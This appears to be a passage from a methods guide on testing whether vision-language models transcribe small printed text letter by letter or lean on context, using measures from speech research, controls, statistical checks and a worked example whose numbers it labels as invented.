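| Non-word | Same as random strings | Somewhat better than random strings | Sometimes "market" | About the same as alone |
| Random string | Depends only on letter height | Worst score | About the same as alone, rarely "market" | About the same as alone |
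| Misspelling | Same as random strings, almost never "market" | Sometimes "market" | Often "market" | "market" less often than in a fitting sentence |

As the letters shrink, the letter-level reader's accuracy falls by the same amount on everything, while the context reader's accuracy falls far more on random strings than on common words. At the largest letter height, both may score close to 100% on everything except misspellings.

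Poor results on random strings don't by themselves prove that a model relies on context, since unfamiliar output and other problems can also cause them. Comparing results across the three settings gives better evidence, because the printed item is identical in each.

### Do the letters succeed or fail together?

A test devised for speech can show whether a model reads each letter independently. Boothroyd and Nittrouer (1988), in *Mathematical treatment of context effects in phoneme and word recognition*, played words and nonsense syllables to people through noise. They compared how often listeners got a whole item right with how often they got each sound right. For print, let W be the share of items that are exactly right and L the share of letters that are right. Then

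W = L^j, so j = ln W ÷ ln L.

If the letters are independent, the chance of getting all six right is L multiplied by itself six times, and j is 6. If getting one letter right guarantees the rest, W equals L and j is 1. The measure j is therefore the number of independent parts that the item seems to have. Here are two invented results for six-letter items:

| Item | L | W | j | Wrong letters per misread item |
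|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.90 | 0.53 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Common words | 0.97 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The last column shows the reason for the difference. Misread random strings usually have one wrong letter, as expected if the model misreads each letter independently. Misread words have three wrong letters on average, because the model tends to either get the whole word right or write a different one.

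In the speech experiment, nonsense syllables of three sounds gave a j of 3.07, very close to the 3 expected if listeners recognized each sound independently, while real words gave 2.46. For four-word sequences, j was 4.13 for random words such as "girls white car blink", 3.33 for grammatical nonsense such as "ducks eat old tape", and 2.21 for sensible sentences.

Visual problems can also lower j. Suppose a model ignores language and reads 98% of the letters correctly in nine images out of ten, but bad alignment with the patch grid cuts this to 30% in the tenth. L is then 0.912 and W is 0.797, which gives a j of about 2.5. The errors cluster because one image is harder to read than the others. The same problem would lower j for random strings, so the evidence that a model uses language is how much lower j is for words than for random strings on the same kind of image.

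The measure also becomes unstable near 0% and 100%. In the table above, changing W for common words from 0.94 to 0.96 would lower j from 2.0 to 1.3. Boothroyd and Nittrouer therefore left out scores below 5% or above 95%, which would exclude the table's result for common words. Using smaller letters can bring both scores within this range.

Misspellings need a separate count of how many the model corrects. A model that changes "makret" to "market" gets only two letters wrong, so such corrections may barely lower j.

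### How much does the sentence help?

The simplest measure is the gain in accuracy from adding a fitting sentence, but a model that already reads 95% of the items has little room to improve. Boothroyd and Nittrouer compared error rates instead:

error rate in a sentence = (error rate alone)^k.

If k is 1, the sentence makes no difference. Suppose the sentence raises accuracy on common words from 60% to 84%. The error rate falls from 0.40 to 0.16, which is 0.40 squared, so k is 2. With the same k, a model that starts at 90% would rise to 99%. Its gain is 9 points instead of 24, although by this measure the sentence helps both models equally.

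For people listening through noise, k was 2.72 for words in sensible sentences compared with random word sequences, and it stayed fairly constant as the noise changed. If a VLM's k also stays constant across letter heights, one number can describe how much the model benefits from a sentence. For misspellings, a fitting sentence may increase errors, which would make k less than 1.

### Controls without the image

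The tester first gives the model each sentence as typed text, with the item blanked out and no image, and asks for the missing word. The model should often guess "market" for the fitting sentence and almost never for the unfitting one. The tester replaces sentences that fail this check before looking at any image results. The guessing rate also serves as a baseline for those results. If the model fills the blank correctly 60% of the time, a score of 60% on common words in fitting sentences is no evidence that it read them.

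In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control for questions about pictures. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions with the image and only 5% to 9% without it, so most of the questions required the image.

A second control gives the model the items as typed text and asks it to copy them exactly. If it changes "makret" to "market" here as well, the error doesn't depend on reading an image.

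With an open model, a tester can also compare the image gain of the printed form with that of the usual form, to tell weak image evidence from a strong prior. Some software doesn't allow this comparison, so Karamolegkou and colleagues could make it for only three of their five VLMs.

### What could mislead the tester

| Problem | How it distorts the result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal tokenisation | "market" may be one text token and "rkmtea" four, so the string has more chances to go wrong | Compare items with the same number of tokens, and use the typed copying test |
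| Image downscaling | The service shrinks the image, so the letters are smaller than intended | Repeat some items on a larger blank canvas and see whether accuracy falls |
| A prompt that invites correction | "Extract the content" may suggest that clean text is welcome | Run the misspellings with a neutral prompt and a strict one, and report both |
| Scoring that normalises spelling | A spelling or clean-up step turns "makret" into "market" before the comparison | Score some invented transcripts whose correct categories are known |
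| Hidden OCR tools | The service runs an OCR program or enlarges part of the image before the model answers | Switch tools off and inspect the log of tool calls |
| Memorised passages | The model recalls a known text and doesn't need to read it | Write new sentences and run the blanked-out version |
| Questions that test use | The model reads the word but fails to apply it | Ask only for a transcript |

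Downscaling can make letters much smaller. Karamolegkou and colleagues limited images to about one million pixels and shrank larger pages to fit. Under that limit, a page of 3,000×2,000 pixels would shrink to about 41% of its original width and height, so letters 24 pixels high would become about 10 pixels high. A tester who didn't know this would confuse these two heights, both of which are in the test.

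Matching the number of tokens is only a partial fix, because a random string made of two tokens may be unusually word-like. The copying test is also needed.

Testers may be unable to rule out hidden tools on a commercial service. Their results then apply to the service as a whole. They are still useful to someone who plans to use it, but they are weaker evidence of how the model itself reads.

The questions also affect how hard a test is. Singla and colleagues wrote new questions about the same 540 images, and Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on the hardest new set. Because the images were the same, their legibility can't explain the drop.

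### How many items, and is the difference real?

Every set appears in every condition, so the tester can compare results set by set. McNemar's test uses only the sets on which two conditions give different results. If the conditions don't really differ, each should give the better result on about half of those sets.

The number of sets needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

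n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² ÷ δ²,

where d is the share of sets in which the conditions disagree and δ is the difference between them. To detect a difference of 6 points when 10% of the sets disagree, a tester needs about 216 sets. The 300 sets suggested here leave some margin. They also limit what a zero can mean, since a model that restores none of 300 misspellings could still have a true rate of up to about 1%.

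For j, a bootstrap is simpler. The tester draws 300 sets at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and calculates j for words, j for random strings and the difference between them. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the range of uncertainty. Boothroyd and Nittrouer warn that j and k vary a great deal from test to test unless the number of items is very large.

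The tester should choose the main comparisons before running the test. With three or four of them, the tester should use Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that a lucky result is less likely to count as a finding. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, should be set to zero. If the service still gives varying answers, the tester should average the answers for each item and count that item once in the analysis.

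### A worked example

The table compares two models on 300 sets. All the numbers are invented.

| Result | Model A, 24 px | Model A, 10 px | Model B, 24 px | Model B, 10 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words exact, alone | 100% | 85% | 99% | 63% |
| Common words exact, fitting sentence | 100% | 94% | 99% | 65% |
| Common words exact, unfitting sentence | 99% | 82% | 99% | 62% |
| Rare words exact, alone | 99% | 68% | 99% | 62% |
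| Non-words exact, alone | 98% | 55% | 98% | 61% |
| Random strings exact, alone | 97% | 40% | 98% | 60% |
| Misspellings exact, fitting sentence | 89% | 22% | 98% | 59% |
| Misspellings restored, alone | 3% | 30% | 0% | 1% |
| Misspellings restored, fitting sentence | 9% | 55% | 0% | 2% |
| Letter accuracy, common words alone | over 99% | 94% | over 99% | 92% |
| Letter accuracy, random strings alone | over 99% | 86% | over 99% | 92% |
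| j, common words alone | not used | 2.6 | not used | 5.5 |
| j, random strings alone | not used | 6.1 | not used | 6.1 |

Model A reads 97% of the random strings when the letters are large, so it can identify letters without context. It still restores 27 of the 300 misspellings (9%) in fitting sentences, compared with 9 (3%) when they appear alone. Suppose it restored 6 misspellings in both settings, 21 only in the sentence and 3 only alone. If the setting made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 3 would occur about three times in 10,000. The sentence therefore affects what Model A writes even when the letters are clear.

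At 10 pixels, Model A relies on context much more. Its accuracy rises from 40% on random strings to 55% on non-words, 68% on rare words and 85% on common words. Familiar letter patterns seem to explain the first increase, and knowledge of the words the other two. A fitting sentence raises accuracy on common words to 94%, which gives a k of about 1.5. The two values of j also support the view that the model uses context. Its accuracy on random strings is what we would expect if it read six separate letters, while its accuracy on common words fits fewer than three separate parts. Visual problems shared by all the images can't explain the low value for words, because they would affect random strings too.

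Model B is close to the letter-level end at both sizes. At 10 pixels its accuracy hardly depends on the kind of item, and a fitting sentence adds only 2 points. Its j is 0.6 lower for words than for random strings, but with 300 sets that gap could easily be due to chance.

A test on ordinary prose in small type would favour Model A, which reads 94% of common words in fitting sentences, compared with 65% for Model B. Model B is better at reading product codes in the same type, but its 60% accuracy is still too low for most uses. A user with such documents should scan them at a higher resolution, since both models read at least 97% of random strings at 24 pixels. Even at that size, Model B is the safer choice if the transcription must preserve misspellings.
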